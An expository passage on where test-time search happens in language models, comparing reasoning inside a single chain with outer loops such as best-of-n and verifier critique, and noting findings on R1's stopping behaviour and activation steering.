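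Where the search runs only partly determines whether a later attempt has access to an earlier failure. A single unbranched chain guarantees access, since every later token depends on the text so far. Parallel threads inside a run lack access to each other's failures until they join, while an external critique loop provides it by pasting the failed draft into the next prompt. Access depends on whether the text of the failure reaches the later attempt, so an outer loop that passes on every attempt and objection has no disadvantage in this respect.

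A model is more likely to control when a search stops if the search runs inside its own chain, but the two don't always go together. A reasoning model normally ends its own chain, while in best-of-n a developer chooses the number of samples. Yet *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that R1 can't monitor the length of its own reasoning and wasn't trained to. Boppana and colleagues found that R1 often kept writing long after its answer could be read from its activations. The end of a chain therefore doesn't show that the model has judged the question settled. A verifier in an outer loop can come closer to making that judgement if it approves a solution because it finds no remaining fault. Repeated layers run entirely inside the network, but GLM-5.4's design fixes the number of passes at two.

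Whether the search runs inside one chain or in an outside loop also doesn't determine where the standard for judging solutions comes from. When a model writes "wait" and corrects itself within a chain, its weights supply the standard, but they also supply much of it when a loop prompts the same model to judge its own solutions. A model can also run an outside test in the middle of a chain and abandon its approach because the test failed.

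Where the search runs does affect how someone can change the choice. In a best-of-n loop, a developer can change the answer from 18 to 26 by swapping the scorer, without altering any of the eight chains. When the search runs inside one chain, the rejection of 26 is part of the written reasoning, so nobody can reverse it without changing what the network writes.

Outside code can influence a search even when it runs inside one chain. Kim and colleagues added one direction to a small Llama model's activations without changing its weights, and its accuracy was 23.8% or 54.8% depending on the sign. If a developer switched the direction's strength from −10 to 10, outside code would change how the model searched without choosing among its answers.
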